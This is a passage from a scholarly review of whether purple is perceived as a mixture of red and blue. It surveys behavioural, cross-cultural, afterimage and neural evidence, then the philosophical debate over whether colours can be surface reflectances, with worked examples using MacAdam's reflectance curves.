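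Orange fits the idea of a mixture better than purple does. In the first experiment, the average of a student's red and yellow choices correlated with their orange choice at 0.31, rising to 0.65 among the most consistent students. Malkoc and colleagues suggest this may be because red, orange and yellow lie close together on their colour circle, whereas purple is far from its neighbours.

These results are compatible with purple looking reddish and bluish. Malkoc and colleagues propose that the red people see in purple may not be the same "red" they use to judge reds. They also point out that people could use one rule to choose the best red and another to decide where red gives way to blue, or that the visual system might combine cone signals other than by simple addition. In each case, purple would still look reddish. But the results do cast doubt on the standard explanation of that look,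 in which one red-green signal and one yellow-blue signal produce pure red, pure blue and every purple between them.

### A test in the Bolivian Amazon

Most participants in colour experiments grew up with crayons and picture books that taught them which colours are primary. They may describe purple as red plus blue because they learned to. Conway and colleagues therefore worked with the Tsimane', a people of the Bolivian Amazon who do not get this training. Their language has a word close to "red", *jaines*, but speakers often use a single word for green and blue and do not agree on a word for yellow.

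Conway and colleagues showed each person an array of coloured chips running from red through orange and yellow to green, and asked for the chip that was least red and least green. On Hering's theory, anyone with normal colour vision should choose a yellow or a brown, whatever words they know. The 21 English speakers mostly chose from a few yellow chips, while the 58 Tsimane' speakers chose from a much wider part of the array. The 31 Tsimane' speakers who also spoke Spanish, and so knew the word *amarillo* ("yellow"), chose no differently from the other 27. The researchers conclude that having a word for yellow does not explain why English speakers agree, and suggest that early teaching about primary colours might.

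Some of the Tsimane' participants may have misunderstood the task. The researchers could compare the choices of 40 people with their earlier use of colour words, and nine of the 40 had picked a chip they had earlier called red or green. The difference between the two language groups remained when the researchers left those nine out.

A subtler misunderstanding is harder to rule out. The follow-up questions were "Is this chip red?" and "Is this chip green?", and a person could truthfully answer no to both about an orange chip, even though it is reddish according to Hering. The Tsimane' speakers may have been looking for a chip that was neither red nor green, while the English speakers looked for one without a trace of either hue. If so, the experiment shows that people from different cultures understand the question differently, but leaves open what they see. Conway and colleagues could reply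 that if traces of red and green were as obvious as Hering believed, the Tsimane' speakers would have taken them into account too.

In an earlier study by Lindsey and colleagues, by contrast, Somali speakers asked for a yellow with no red or green in it chose much as English speakers did. Conway and colleagues object that naming yellow in the question gives away the answer. They also report that the two groups differed when naming the elementary hues in colours from across the array. This second task tests the composition claim more directly, although the difference could arise because words such as the Somali *jaale* cover a different range of colours from "yellow".

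Neither the Tsimane' task nor the Somali search for yellow included purple. They bear only indirectly on the claim that people see purple as red plus blue, because they cast doubt on whether everyone sorts hues into the same four elements. A direct test would ask Tsimane' speakers what colours they see in a purple, but this would be difficult to ask because their language has a shared word for green and blue.

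### Afterimages

Textbooks often support opponent-process theory with a demonstration in which the reader stares at a coloured patch, then looks at a grey surface and sees a different colour there. The usual explanation is that Hurvich and Jameson's opponent processes rebound, so red should leave a green afterimage and yellow a blue one.

The colours in that explanation are wrong, as Witzel found in *The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages* (2025). In the first experiment, 31 people stared at a coloured disc for 20 seconds. Grey then replaced the disc, and they chose which of nine surrounding colours best matched the afterimage they saw on the grey. Going by the names people give to the matching colours, red's afterimage was blue, yellow's was purple, green's was pink or purple, and blue's was orange or brown.

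Witzel's explanation needs only the cones. A cone that has been responding strongly becomes less sensitive, so when the grey appears, the least adapted type of cone dominates. For each type, the model subtracts the response to the coloured patch from the response to the grey and divides the result by the response to the patch:

afterimage signal = (grey − patch) / patch

The even purple in the earlier table had responses of L = 1.0, M = 0.7 and S = 2.0. A matching grey would have L = 0.85, M = 0.85 and S = 1.7. The formula gives −0.15 for the L-cones, +0.21 for the M-cones and −0.15 for the S-cones. The M-cones dominate, so the afterimage should look green, which is what people called it. Opponent-process theory predicts a similar colour. The two explanations make different predictions for a vivid red, which barely stimulates the S-cones and so leaves them sensitive to the grey. The cone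 model predicts a bluish afterimage, and opponent-process theory predicts a green one.

Witzel then tested 52 people with 24 colours, and later 10 people with 72. The 10 people adjusted both the hue and the vividness of a disc until it matched the afterimage. The cone model's predictions of vividness correlated at 0.90 with their average settings. Of the several models Witzel compared, Hering's pairs gave the worst predictions of hue. On a 360-degree hue circle, their average error was 34 degrees greater than the cone model's in the first experiment and 26 degrees greater in the second.

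The model assumes that everyone has the same cones and leaves some variation unexplained, and Witzel accepts that shapes and familiar objects can alter how an afterimage looks. Even so, the textbook argument still fails, because it infers two opponent processes from afterimages that pair red with green and yellow with blue, and people do not see those pairs. Processes that compare cone signals may still exist, but afterimages are no longer a reason to think that they compare red with green and yellow with blue. The composition claim loses a supporting argument but keeps its main one, because purple's afterimage never showed what purple itself looks like.

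### Reports of reddish green

Hering's theory rules out a reddish green, but in 1983 Hewitt Crane and Thomas Piantanida reported an exception. They placed red and green stripes side by side and used an eye tracker to keep the border between them fixed in place on the observer's retina. A border that does not move on the retina fades from view, and the colours on either side spread into each other. Some observers then reported seeing a colour that was both reddish and greenish. Others have disputed this description. In 2006, Hsieh and Tse mixed colours through a similar kind of fading and found that observers could match the result with ordinary in-between colours, so they had not seen a colour that Hering's theory rules out.

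If Crane and Piantanida were right, red and green exclude each other only under normal viewing, and a single process with two opposite states cannot fully explain the exclusion. But this would not help anyone who denies that purple is a compound, because the observers who reported a reddish green were claiming to find two hues in one colour, as people do with purple according to the composition claim.

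### What remains of the case for Hering

Conway and colleagues reject Hering's theory altogether. Besides their own experiment, they cite the variability of people's choices, the reliability of ratings with other sets of names, and studies finding that infants' colour categories include purple and do not match the unique hues. They think red, yellow, green and blue have a special status because of how people use colour and what they learn about it. However, Manalansan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, despite growing doubts about opponent models, researchers still widely treat red-green and blue-yellow as fundamental dimensions of appearance.

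*From pictures to reality*, a paper on how people see depth in pictures, gives the traditional reasons for accepting Hering's model of colour. Hering worked from appearances alone, without assumptions about wavelengths or pigments. Hue cancellation and the discovery of opponent cells later seemed to confirm his proposal. The colour systems that best match human experience, including the Natural Colour System and Munsell's, also derive at least partly from his model.

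The first reason is a good one, because a theory based on how colours look is not refuted when physiologists fail to find the expected cells. Hue cancellation supports the theory much less than it once seemed to, because networks with no opponent stage produce the same curves. The success of the colour systems is also weak evidence about purple. As Malkoc and colleagues point out, Munsell's system has five principal hues, and the fifth is purple. Such a system can represent how similar colours are without treating any of them as a mixture.

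### Purple as a bridge

Boynton later found evidence for the similarity claim without asking people about mixtures. He and his colleagues used 424 coloured chips from a set in which every pair of neighbouring chips is meant to look equally different. They showed the chips one at a time, in random order, and gave people five seconds to name each chip's colour with a single word. Everyone then named them all again in reverse order.

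Boynton treated two colours as linked if people sometimes gave the same chip one name and sometimes the other. Blue and green were linked directly, but red and blue were not, since no chip was called red on one occasion and blue on another. Getting from red to blue in small steps required a third colour, and purple provided the link. People also used "purple" more consistently than any name outside the basic colour vocabulary, such as "peach" or "tan".

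This puts purple between red and blue but gives no reason to think that purple contains them. Boynton notes that yellow lies between orange and green in the same way, and yellow does not seem to contain either.

The experiments that cast doubt on whether people see purple as red plus blue do not challenge its position between the two. Malkoc and colleagues found each student's purple by asking whether a colour was too blue or too red, a method that works only because purple lies between blue and red. Bosten and Boehm's participants treated purple as an ingredient of other colours, but they were still using a circle on which purple lies next to red.

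## Where the order of the hues appears in the brain

People place purple between red and blue whether or not they see it as a mixture of the two. Recordings from the nervous system can show how early in visual processing that order arises and whether any stage codes purple as red plus blue.

### From the eye to the cortex

Signals from the retina reach the cortex through the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay deep in the brain. *Representation of Cone-Opponent Color Space in Macaque Early Visual Cortices* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes three classes of cell there. One class responds to the sum of the L-cone and M-cone signals, so it is sensitive to brightness but not hue. The other two are cone-opponent. One compares L with M, and the other compares S with the sum of L and M.

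These are the same subtractions as in the simplest version of opponent-process theory, and researchers once thought that the LGN contained Hering's red-green and yellow-blue processes. But the cells respond best to colours that differ from Hering's. Against a grey background, a colour that raises the L signal and lowers the M signal looks reddish, and the opposite change looks bluish green. Raising S alone gives lavender rather than pure blue, and lowering it gives lime rather than pure yellow.

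Bohon, Hermann and colleagues (2016), in *Representation of Perceptual Color Space in Macaque Posterior Inferior Temporal Cortex*, locate these four colours and the unique hues in CIELUV, a colour space whose designers tried to make equal distances look equally different. The positions are in degrees round the hue circle:

| Change in cone signals | Colour | Position | Nearest unique hue | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
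| L up, M down | Reddish | 353° | Red, 14° | 21° |
| S down | Lime | 100° | Yellow, 70° | 30° |
| M up, L down | Bluish green | 173° | Green, 139° | 34° |
| S up | Lavender | 280° | Blue, 238° | 42° |

Red is the closest match. Pure yellow requires more L activity relative to M as well as a drop in S, according to *Unique yellow shifts for small and brief stimuli in the central retina*. Similarly, *Sex and vision II* reports that the single wavelengths at which an opponent cell's excitation and inhibition cancel do not look pure.

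Lavender's position is hard to reconcile with the composition claim. At 280 degrees, lavender lies between blue at 238 and red at 14, since the hue scale wraps around at 360. If the ends of the two axes were the hues that look unmixed, lavender would look unmixed and blue would look like a mixture of lavender and bluish green.

Giving the cones different weights would not fully solve the problem. A weighted subtraction is zero along a straight line through grey, so if the yellow-blue process worked that way, pure red and pure green would lie on opposite sides of grey, exactly 180 degrees apart. In Bohon and colleagues' figures they are 125 degrees apart. *The Categorisation of Non-Categorical Colours* cites other work in which the lines joining opposite unique hues through white were also bent.

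LGN cells do not single out pure red or pure blue, but their signals still support the similarity claim. As in the earlier worked example, purple's pair of signals lies between those of red and blue.

Cells later in the visual pathway could combine these signals to respond best to other hues. Mehrani, Mouraviev and Tsotsos (2020), in *Multiplicative modulations enhance diversity of hue-selective cells*, built a computer model in which some cells multiply an L-versus-M signal by an S signal. One of these cells responded best to a hue close to pure green. The model shows that a few simple steps could lead from the LGN's colours to the unique hues, but it doesn't show that the brain takes those steps.

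The human cortex also seems to have mechanisms for hues between the LGN's axes. In *Tuning of cortical color mechanisms revealed using steady-state visually evoked potentials*, Rozman, Watts and colleagues (2025) showed people checkerboards whose odd and even squares flickered at different rates. Electrical activity at the sum of the two rates is thought to arise where the same neural resources process both sets of squares. This activity weakened as the hues of the two sets became less alike, and it weakened similarly for hues on the LGN's axes and hues between them.

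### How to compare patterns of activity

With so many hue preferences in the cortex, two signals are no longer enough to describe the response to a colour. Researchers instead record from many places at once and treat the results as a pattern. Suppose that four cells respond to four colours as follows, in arbitrary units:

| Colour shown | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
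| Red | 9 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Purple | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Blue | 5 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Green | 1 | 5 | 9 | 5 |

Bohon and colleagues define the dissimilarity of two colours as one minus the correlation between their patterns:

dissimilarity = 1 − r

In this small code, purple lies between red and blue. The patterns for purple and red have a correlation of 0.71, so their dissimilarity is 0.29. The dissimilarity is also 0.29 for purple and blue, but it is 1 for red and blue and 1.71 for purple and green.

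Real data contain hundreds of pairs of colours. Multidimensional scaling turns their dissimilarities into a map on which colours with similar neural patterns lie close together. Representational similarity analysis measures how well the brain's order matches the hue circle by correlating the pairs' neural dissimilarities with their distances on the circle. A correlation near 1 means close agreement, and one near 0 means none.

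### The order in human visual cortex

Brouwer and Heeger (2009), in *Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex*, looked for the order of the hues with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue. Five people in a scanner viewed ring patterns in eight hues, equally light and evenly spaced round a hue circle. Throughout, they watched for a particular sequence of letters at the centre of the screen, a task that did not involve the colours.

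A computer program used the pooled data of all five people to identify which of the eight hues a person was seeing. It was right 93 per cent of the time from activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 73 per cent of the time from activity in V4, a later area. Guessing would have been right 12.5 per cent of the time.

V4 was nevertheless the area that had the hues in order. Brouwer and Heeger plotted each pattern on the two dimensions along which the patterns varied most. In V4, the eight hues formed a ring in the same order as the hue circle. A neighbouring area, VO1, had a similar ring with one hue out of place. In V1, purple was on the same side as green and yellow, and blue was on the other side with red and orange. The patterns in an area can therefore distinguish purple from every other hue even if purple does not fall between red and blue on those two dimensions.

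Brouwer and Heeger also trained a model on seven of the hues and tested whether it could identify the eighth. In V1, accuracy was 81 per cent for hues included in the training and 45 per cent for hues left out. In V4, accuracy did not drop significantly for the hues left out. We would expect this if V4's response to purple is roughly halfway between its responses to the hues on either side.

The evidence for a difference between V1 and V4 is good but not overwhelming. The score for order counted how often a hue's nearest neighbours in the brain were also its neighbours on the hue circle, a measure that Brouwer and Heeger call "ad hoc". The difference was less pronounced in individuals than in the pooled data, but still statistically significant across the five participants (p = 0.04). Some other pairs of dimensions in V1 put the hues in a better order, but the best pair accounted for less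 than 2 per cent of the variation in V1's responses.

### Cells and patches in macaques

An fMRI signal combines the activity of many cells. Bohon and colleagues analysed recordings from single cells in two macaques, monkeys whose colour vision is very similar to humans'. Of these cells, 300 were in "globs", millimetre-sized patches in and around V4 that respond especially strongly to colour, and 181 were in the tissue between the globs. Each monkey looked at a fixed spot while a bar appeared in one of 45 hues at one of three brightness levels.

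On the map for the glob cells, the hues ran in a circle from blue through cyan, green, yellow, orange, red and purple back to blue. Neural dissimilarity in these cells correlated with distance on the hue circle at 0.68 to 0.72, depending on brightness. For cells outside the globs, the correlation was 0.43 to 0.56, and their map mixed cyan with blue and purple.

The order of the hues may already be present before V4. When Bohon and colleagues simulated a population of LGN cells, the correlation was even higher than in V4, between 0.83 and 0.96. The comparison favours the simulation, because the researchers calculated its responses from each colour's angle in CIELUV, the same space that supplied the hue circle, and because real cells are much noisier. Even so, 72 per cent of the simulated cells preferred one of the four cone-opponent colours in the first table, so a population can evidently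 represent the hues in order without containing cells for every hue.

The glob cells seem distinctive because each responds to a narrower range of hues and their preferences together cover the whole hue circle. The cells that responded best to purple had the narrowest range of all. A purple bar therefore strongly excites cells that prefer purple, as well as any that prefer red or blue. This counts against the idea that the brain represents purple only by the joint activity of "red" cells and "blue" cells.

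An earlier analysis by Stoughton and Conway had suggested that glob cells favour the unique hues, or at least red, green and blue. Mollon objected that the experiment used the most vivid colours the screen could produce, and some were more vivid than others. A cell might respond most to a vivid blue even if it would respond more to a neighbouring hue of equal vividness. When Bohon and colleagues allowed for differences in vividness, the best model had the cells' preferred hues spread almost evenly round the circle. It accounted for only about half of the variation in the cells' responses, so a small bias towards the unique hues remains possible.

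Du and colleagues filmed the surface of the cortex in three anaesthetised macaques and found a similar trend towards even coverage. Active tissue reflects light differently, so they could locate the patches that responded most strongly to each of eight hues. In V1, the patches for the hue that raises only the S signal were much smaller than the others. The imbalance was weaker in V2, the next visual area, and had almost disappeared in V4.

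In this experiment a computer program identified hues more accurately from V4 than from V1, the reverse of the human result. The scale of the measurements may explain the difference. The blocks in the human study were 3 millimetres across, whereas hue patches in the macaque cortex are less than a millimetre. Brouwer and Heeger warn that an area could have many colour-selective cells and still give poor results in fMRI if cells with different preferences are evenly mixed within each block. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much colour information an area contains.

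### Electrical responses to hue

If the brain treats the unique hues differently, the difference might appear in the timing of its response. Forder, Bosten and colleagues (2017), in *A neural signature of the unique hues*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 23 people as colours appeared one at a time. The participants had first chosen their own versions of the four unique hues and of orange, lime, teal and purple. They pressed a button whenever a target colour appeared.

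The posterior P2, a wave at the back of the head, peaked earlier for the unique hues than for the other four (p = 0.004). The difference arose about 230 milliseconds after a colour appeared. Two earlier waves, which reflect the first stages of visual processing, showed no such difference. Forder and colleagues call the later stage "post-perceptual", and other research has linked the P2 to attention, memory and language.

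Forder and colleagues doubt that colour names explain the result. "Purple" and "orange" are basic colour words too, and people responded to purple and orange targets about as quickly as to red, yellow, green and blue ones. This is a reasonable reply to the idea that the unique hues are just easier to name, but it is less convincing against the idea that people learn to give those four a special status. Every participant was a native speaker of British English, so Forder and colleagues recommend testing infants and people from other cultures.

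The difference in timing between the two groups of hues also does not show whether the brain combines responses to red and blue to produce purple. Combining them might take slightly longer, but the brain might also be slower with purple because it is a less important category.

Another electrical study, *Asymmetries in hue percepts and early cortical color coding* (Macyczko, Kavcar and colleagues, 2026), concerns the spacing of the hues. Equal steps round a circle of cone-opponent signals change the hue more around yellow than around green or magenta. The researchers showed ten people striped patterns that varied between two hues, up to 100 degrees apart on this circle, and recorded the response over the visual cortex. A given separation produced a larger response around yellow than around magenta, blue or green.

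The same people also adjusted stripes until the colour differences in two patterns looked equally large. Stripes around yellow needed about 16 degrees less separation than stripes around green, but those around magenta needed only about 6 degrees less. The purples therefore span a wide range of cone-opponent signals, and the cortex responds relatively weakly to differences among the purples.

Macyczko and colleagues conclude that the uneven spacing arises early in the cortex, although they accept that feedback from later areas could contribute. Their fMRI follow-up, Macyczko, Peterson and colleagues' *Neural origins of hue asymmetries* (2026), supports an early origin. The perceived size of a difference between hues predicted activity in early visual areas, perhaps including V1, better than the size of that difference in cone-opponent signals did. This is compatible with Brouwer and Heeger's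 finding that V1 has the hues out of order, because they examined how the patterns for single hues are arranged, while the follow-up measured how strongly the brain responds to a difference between two hues.

Macyczko, Kavcar and colleagues compare how the cortex might code hue with how it codes the orientation of lines. The cortex has cells for many orientations, not just horizontal and vertical. A diagonal line excites cells tuned to diagonals. Its orientation lies between horizontal and vertical, but it is not made up of a horizontal line and a vertical one. If the cortex codes hue in the same way, purple can lie between red and blue in the brain without being coded as a compound of the two.

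### Rating the red in purple

Most of these experiments did not require participants to judge how much red a colour contained. In *Uncovering the neural representations of color appearance*, Ambati, Narhi-Martinez and colleagues (2026) had ten people make such judgements in an fMRI scanner. The participants saw rotating spirals in eight hues, which again included purple and were again set for each person. In separate blocks, they rated each spiral's redness, yellowness, greenness or blueness as "none", "some", "mostly" or "all".

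In and around V4, hues that looked similar produced similar patterns of activity, whichever component people were rating. Parts of the frontal and parietal cortex were not selective for colour when people simply looked at the spirals, but during the ratings their activity patterns resembled Hering's scheme and depended on both the hue and the task.

This is the most direct neural evidence for a code based on Hering's four hues, but the rating task could also explain it. Someone rating redness would probably answer "some" for both purple and orange and "none" for green. A region that coded the answer, or the decision behind it, would have similar patterns for purple and orange during that task even if neither colour looked like a mixture. Asking people to rate "purpleness" or "orangeness" would be a useful control. If the same regions then had patterns based on those hues, their activity would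 reflect the question rather than a special status for red, yellow, green and blue.

The result for V4 is also limited because all four tasks involved rating a Hering component. Lin, Takano and colleagues (2026), in *Cortical Representation of Colors During Hue-Scaling and Color-Categorizing Tasks*, compared tasks that differed more. People viewed 12 hues while rating their red, green, blue and yellow components, sorting them into colour categories, or ignoring them to concentrate on letters. In early visual areas, activity patterns clustered more tightly during rating than during sorting. The task can therefore affect neural similarity even at an early stage.

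The evidence that the visual cortex codes hues by similarity is considerably stronger than the evidence that it codes them as amounts of four basic hues. Studies have found the order of the hues in people and in macaques, in fMRI and in single cells, and with tasks that did not involve naming colours. The two findings that favour Hering's theory come from a late electrical wave and from regions outside the visual cortex, and neither shows that the response to purple is made up of a red part and a blue part.

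### From neural order to colour experience

Whether purple lies between red and blue in the brain depends partly on how researchers measure similarity. Brouwer and Heeger, like Bohon and colleagues, simulated cone-opponent cells, but in Brouwer and Heeger's simulation the hues did not form an ordered ring in the two dimensions along which the responses varied most. Subtracting the responses of opposite cells still recovers the two cone-opponent signals, which do put the hues in a ring.

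Different measures of dissimilarity can disagree even about a single pair of colours. Suppose that a more vivid purple doubled all four responses to purple in the earlier example, to 16, 16, 4 and 4. Correlation ignores overall strength, so the dissimilarity between the two purples would be zero. The straight-line distance between their patterns, however, would be 11.7 units, compared with only 4.5 units between the original purple and red. Neither measure is wrong, but anyone who claims that neural similarity matches perceived similarity has to specify which measure they mean, and ideally give a reason to think that later stages of the brain are sensitive to it.

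The choice of colours also affects the result. *Temporal dynamics of the neural representation of hue and luminance polarity* describes an analysis of the brain's magnetic fields in which the similarities among colours depended on a combination of their hue and whether they were lighter or darker than the background. Brouwer and Heeger's experiment used a ring of equally light colours, so it could not show the effect of differences in lightness.

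Even a good match between brain activity and perceived hue on every measure would only be a correlation. The electrical response that Macyczko, Kavcar and colleagues recorded follows the perceived spacing of the hues, but they note that people can lose colour vision through damage to later parts of the cortex while responses of this kind remain normal. The response may be a step towards colour experience, but it is not enough to produce it. V4 is a better candidate because its order resembles the hue circle more closely, and some philosophers rely on that resemblance when they argue that brain states shape what colour experience is like. But these experiments only recorded the brain's responses to colours. To find out whether V4's activity makes purple look similar to red, researchers would have to change that activity while keeping the light the same, and ask people whether purple looked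 different.

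## The argument that colours cannot be reflectances

The order of the hues can be found in the visual cortex, but colour physicalists need it to be in surfaces. If purple, blue and green are reflectance-types, whatever is true of the colours must be true of the reflectance-types, including how similar they are to each other. Davies (2014) notes in *The inscrutability of colour similarity* that many philosophers regard this requirement as the greatest threat to colour physicalism.

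### The argument from similarity

Davies sets out the structural-mismatch argument roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that colour physicalism is true, so that blue, purple and green are each a particular reflectance-type.
2. Blue is more similar to purple than to green.
3. If the colours are those reflectance-types, then blue is more similar to purple than to green if and only if the blue reflectance-type is more similar to the purple one than to the green one.
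4. The blue reflectance-type is not more similar to the purple one than to the green one.
5. Therefore, colour physicalism is false.

The third step applies Leibniz's law, the principle that if two names stand for the same thing, whatever is true of it under one name is true under the other. How the colours compare seems obvious to anyone who looks at them, so most of the dispute is about how the reflectance-types compare.

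The argument needs only a claim about similarity, so it does not depend on purple looking like a mixture. But it matters which colour the comparison starts from. The claim that purple is more like blue than like green follows almost entirely from the order of the hues, because the shorter route round the hue circle from purple to green passes through blue. Blue lies between purple and green, so which of the two it resembles more depends on how the hues are spaced. The Natural Colour System puts blue nearer to an even purple than to green, which supports Davies's version of the objection. Byrne and Hilbert's version starts from purple instead.

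Pautz's *How Does Colour Experience Represent the World?* uses Davies's form of the argument against tracking representationalism, the view that the external properties a brain state detects determine what an experience is like. In the version Pautz discusses, the colours people experience are reflectances, so the mismatch is a problem for that theory too. Neither conclusion rules out physicalism about experience. Pautz suggests that the similarities come from the brain, which responds quite differently to blue and green reflectances even though they are alike.

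### Hardin's argument from mixture

Hardin's argument is based on the division into unique and binary hues. In a passage that Byrne and Hilbert quote, he observes that a red can be free of yellow and blue, whereas an orange that is neither reddish nor yellowish is impossible. The same reasoning applies to purple:

1. Some reds are unmixed, but every purple must be both reddish and bluish.
2. If red and purple are reflectance-types, the red type must allow unmixed members and the purple type must exclude them.
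3. Reflectances are neither mixed nor unmixed.
4. Therefore, red and purple are not reflectance-types.

Hardin (1998), in *Philosophy and Color*, defends the premise about reflectances by arguing that it makes no sense to call a reflectance elementary or mixed. He accepts that reflectances help cause colour experience, but denies that this makes them colours. In the earlier passage he also requires physicalists to describe the division between elementary and mixed colours in physical terms alone, so sorting surfaces by whether people say their colours look mixed would not be enough.

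Hardin's argument needs a strong form of the composition claim, that purple not only looks compound but must be compound. This premise is less secure than the similarity argument's. If Arstila is right that purple seems compound because people describe it in terms of the neighbouring hues, Hardin's argument fails, but the similarity argument is unaffected.

The premise about reflectances can also be questioned. *The structure of color experience and the existence of surface colors* describes the claim that the division has no basis in the physical stimulus as a widespread assumption, and reconsiders the argument that depends on it. In Byrne and Hilbert's statement of Hardin's objection, the reflectance-type of purple is not in any intelligible sense a mixture of those of red and blue. A physicalist could answer by finding an intelligible sense in which it is.

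### The curves for purple, blue and green

Pautz supports the premise about reflectance-types with curves that the colour scientist David MacAdam published in 1985. Each curve shows how much light a typical material of one colour reflects at every visible wavelength. Cosson (2026), in *Neural Dependence and Sensory–External Incongruence under Naïve Realism*, a master's thesis at Massey University in New Zealand, gives digitised versions of these curves and of MacAdam's red. They yield the following values, as proportions of the incoming light:

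| Wavelength | Purple | Blue | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 nm | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 450 nm | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 500 nm | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 550 nm | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 600 nm | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 650 nm | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| 700 nm | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.76 |

The blue material reflects about half the light at short wavelengths, with a peak near 470 nm, and between a fifth and a quarter at long wavelengths. The green material has a lower peak just beyond 500 nm. The purple material reflects a lot of light at both ends of the spectrum and least in the middle, near 555 nm.

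Pautz concludes that the blue reflectance is no closer to the purple one than to the green one and, if anything, is closer to the green. The blue and green curves each have a single hump, whereas the purple curve dips where the green curve is fairly high. Byrne and Hilbert, who defend colour physicalism, concede that such curves show no obvious respect in which purple's reflectance-type is more similar to blue's than to green's.

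### Choosing a measure of similarity

Looking at curves is an informal way to judge similarity, and a calculation requires a choice of measure. The following example uses three invented surfaces, with reflectances for short, middle and long wavelengths:

| Invented surface | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Blue | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Green | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

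One measure is plain distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences:

blue to green = √(0.25² + 0.15² + 0²) = 0.29

blue to purple = √(0² + 0.10² + 0.30²) = 0.32

Blue is slightly nearer to green than to purple, as Pautz's premise requires. If differences in the short band count double, the distance from blue to green rises to √(0.50² + 0.15²) = 0.52. The distance from blue to purple stays at 0.32, because the blue and purple surfaces reflect the same amount of short-wave light. Blue is now much nearer to purple than to green, although the surfaces have not changed.

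MacAdam's curves give similar results. The unweighted distance over the seven wavelengths in the first table is 0.58 from blue to green and 0.95 from blue to purple, which supports Pautz. Doubling the differences at 400 and 450 nm changes these distances to 1.05 and 1.00, which makes blue slightly nearer to purple than to green.

Measuring from purple gives a different result, even with plain distance. MacAdam's purple is 0.95 from his blue, 1.02 from his red and 1.36 from his green, so it is closer to both red and blue than to green, as the similarity claim requires. For these curves, the mismatch is in the spacing of the hues around blue, and purple still falls between red and blue.

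The argument therefore depends on which measure is the natural one, and there is no clear physical reason to prefer plain distance. Plain distance gives equal weight to equal steps of wavelength. Giving equal weight to equal steps of photon energy is just as justified physically, and would give a nanometre at 400 nm about three times the weight of one at 700 nm. With MacAdam's curves, this change brings the distances from blue to green and from blue to purple closer together but does not reverse their order.

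Another option is to weight wavelengths by how the cones respond to them. The result would still be a fact about surfaces, but the reason for choosing that measure would come from the eye. Byrne and Hilbert could accept this, since they already say that the reflectance-types they identify with colours would not interest a physicist unconcerned with human perceivers. Hardin could not accept it, because he requires a description in physical terms alone.

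A physicalist cannot choose the weights just because they give the right answer. With enough freedom to adjust them, someone could make almost any set of surfaces match almost any order. In *On the Reality (and Diversity) of Objective Colors*, the philosopher Paul Churchland takes a more principled approach. He proposes a new way to construe the space of possible reflectance curves and argues that its structure then matches that of human colour space. If so, the premise about reflectance-types is false, and philosophers accepted it because they were comparing the curves in the wrong way.

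### Whether surfaces and brains get equal treatment

Pautz also makes the stronger claim that no natural measure puts blue's reflectance closer to purple's than to green's. *In Defense of the Armchair* disputes this. The blue and purple curves both peak before 500 nm and are above 0.4 over a substantial part of the spectrum, while the green curve does neither. Epstein finds these comparisons as natural as the one based on humps. Any two things are similar in some respect, and looking at the curves does not settle which respect matters.

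Epstein's examples cast doubt on Pautz's claim about every natural measure, but they are weak evidence that reflectances have the order of the hues. With three curves to compare, anyone who knows which two are supposed to be alike can probably find some feature they share.

Epstein also argues that Pautz holds surfaces to a stricter standard than brains. Pautz claims that experience matches brain activity well but external properties poorly. He uses this difference to argue against naïve realism, the view that perceived objects, rather than the perceiver's brain, determine what an experience is like. Epstein rejects naïve realism too, but thinks this is a bad argument against it.

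Epstein's main example is smell. In one study that Pautz cites, a simple average of brain activity showed no substantial differences between odours, and the match with experience appeared only after more elaborate analysis. The good match in the brain therefore depends on counting complex measures as well as simple ones. Once complex measures count, Epstein sees every reason to expect a match with external properties too, because few researchers have looked for one with similar methods. At least one such measure must exist for colour, since the visual system turns reflectances into responses that are more alike for blue and purple than for blue and green.

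For colour, however, Bohon and colleagues found the hue circle in macaque cortex with a fairly simple measure of dissimilarity, based on correlation. For the reflectances in the first table, this measure gives a dissimilarity of 0.48 between blue and green and 1.37 between blue and purple. Using it for both surfaces and brains therefore favours Pautz.

Epstein's complaint is stronger when it is about where researchers look. Brouwer and Heeger found that activity in V4, but not in V1, follows the order of the hues, and Pautz can rely on V4 because of this match. A naïve realist could fairly ask for the same freedom to search among the properties of surfaces.

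Pautz argues that physicalists about smell face the same problem. Citral and one form of limonene both smell of citrus, but limonene's molecule is, if anything, more like carvone's than citral's, and carvone smells minty. A measure designed for reflectances would not help here. Epstein points to machine-learning models that predict how a molecule will smell from its structure. These suggest that some complex relation among molecules matches the similarities among smells, though chemists might not find that relation natural.

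### Deriving purple from red and blue

Cosson objects that Pautz compares purple, blue and green but leaves out red. On Cosson's view, purple is similar to blue because it looks partly blue and partly red, so the comparison ignores one of the two hues we see in purple.

Cosson therefore tried to derive the purple curve from the red and blue ones, starting with addition. MacAdam's purple curve roughly follows the outline of the red and blue curves laid over each other, but lies above it. Simple addition could give a reflectance of more than 1, which would mean that a surface reflected more light than it received. Cosson avoided this by borrowing Einstein's formula for adding velocities, with total reflectance in place of the speed of light:

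derived purple = (red + blue) / (1 + red × blue)

At 550 nm, red is 0.05 and blue is 0.32, so the formula gives 0.36, very close to the 0.35 of MacAdam's purple. At 450 nm it gives 0.56, but the actual value is 0.66. Cosson chose the formula because it adds two quantities without exceeding a limit, and does not suggest that relativity has anything to do with pigments.

Cosson acknowledges that this looks like reverse engineering, since he got the idea of adding the curves from looking at the purple one. He then tested a simpler rule, averaging the two curves, on orange. The average of the yellow and red curves levels off between about 550 and 580 nm, where MacAdam's orange curve rises steeply. Cosson suspects a peculiarity in MacAdam's measurements or choice of material, and points out that an orange chip from the Munsell system has a slight plateau in that region.

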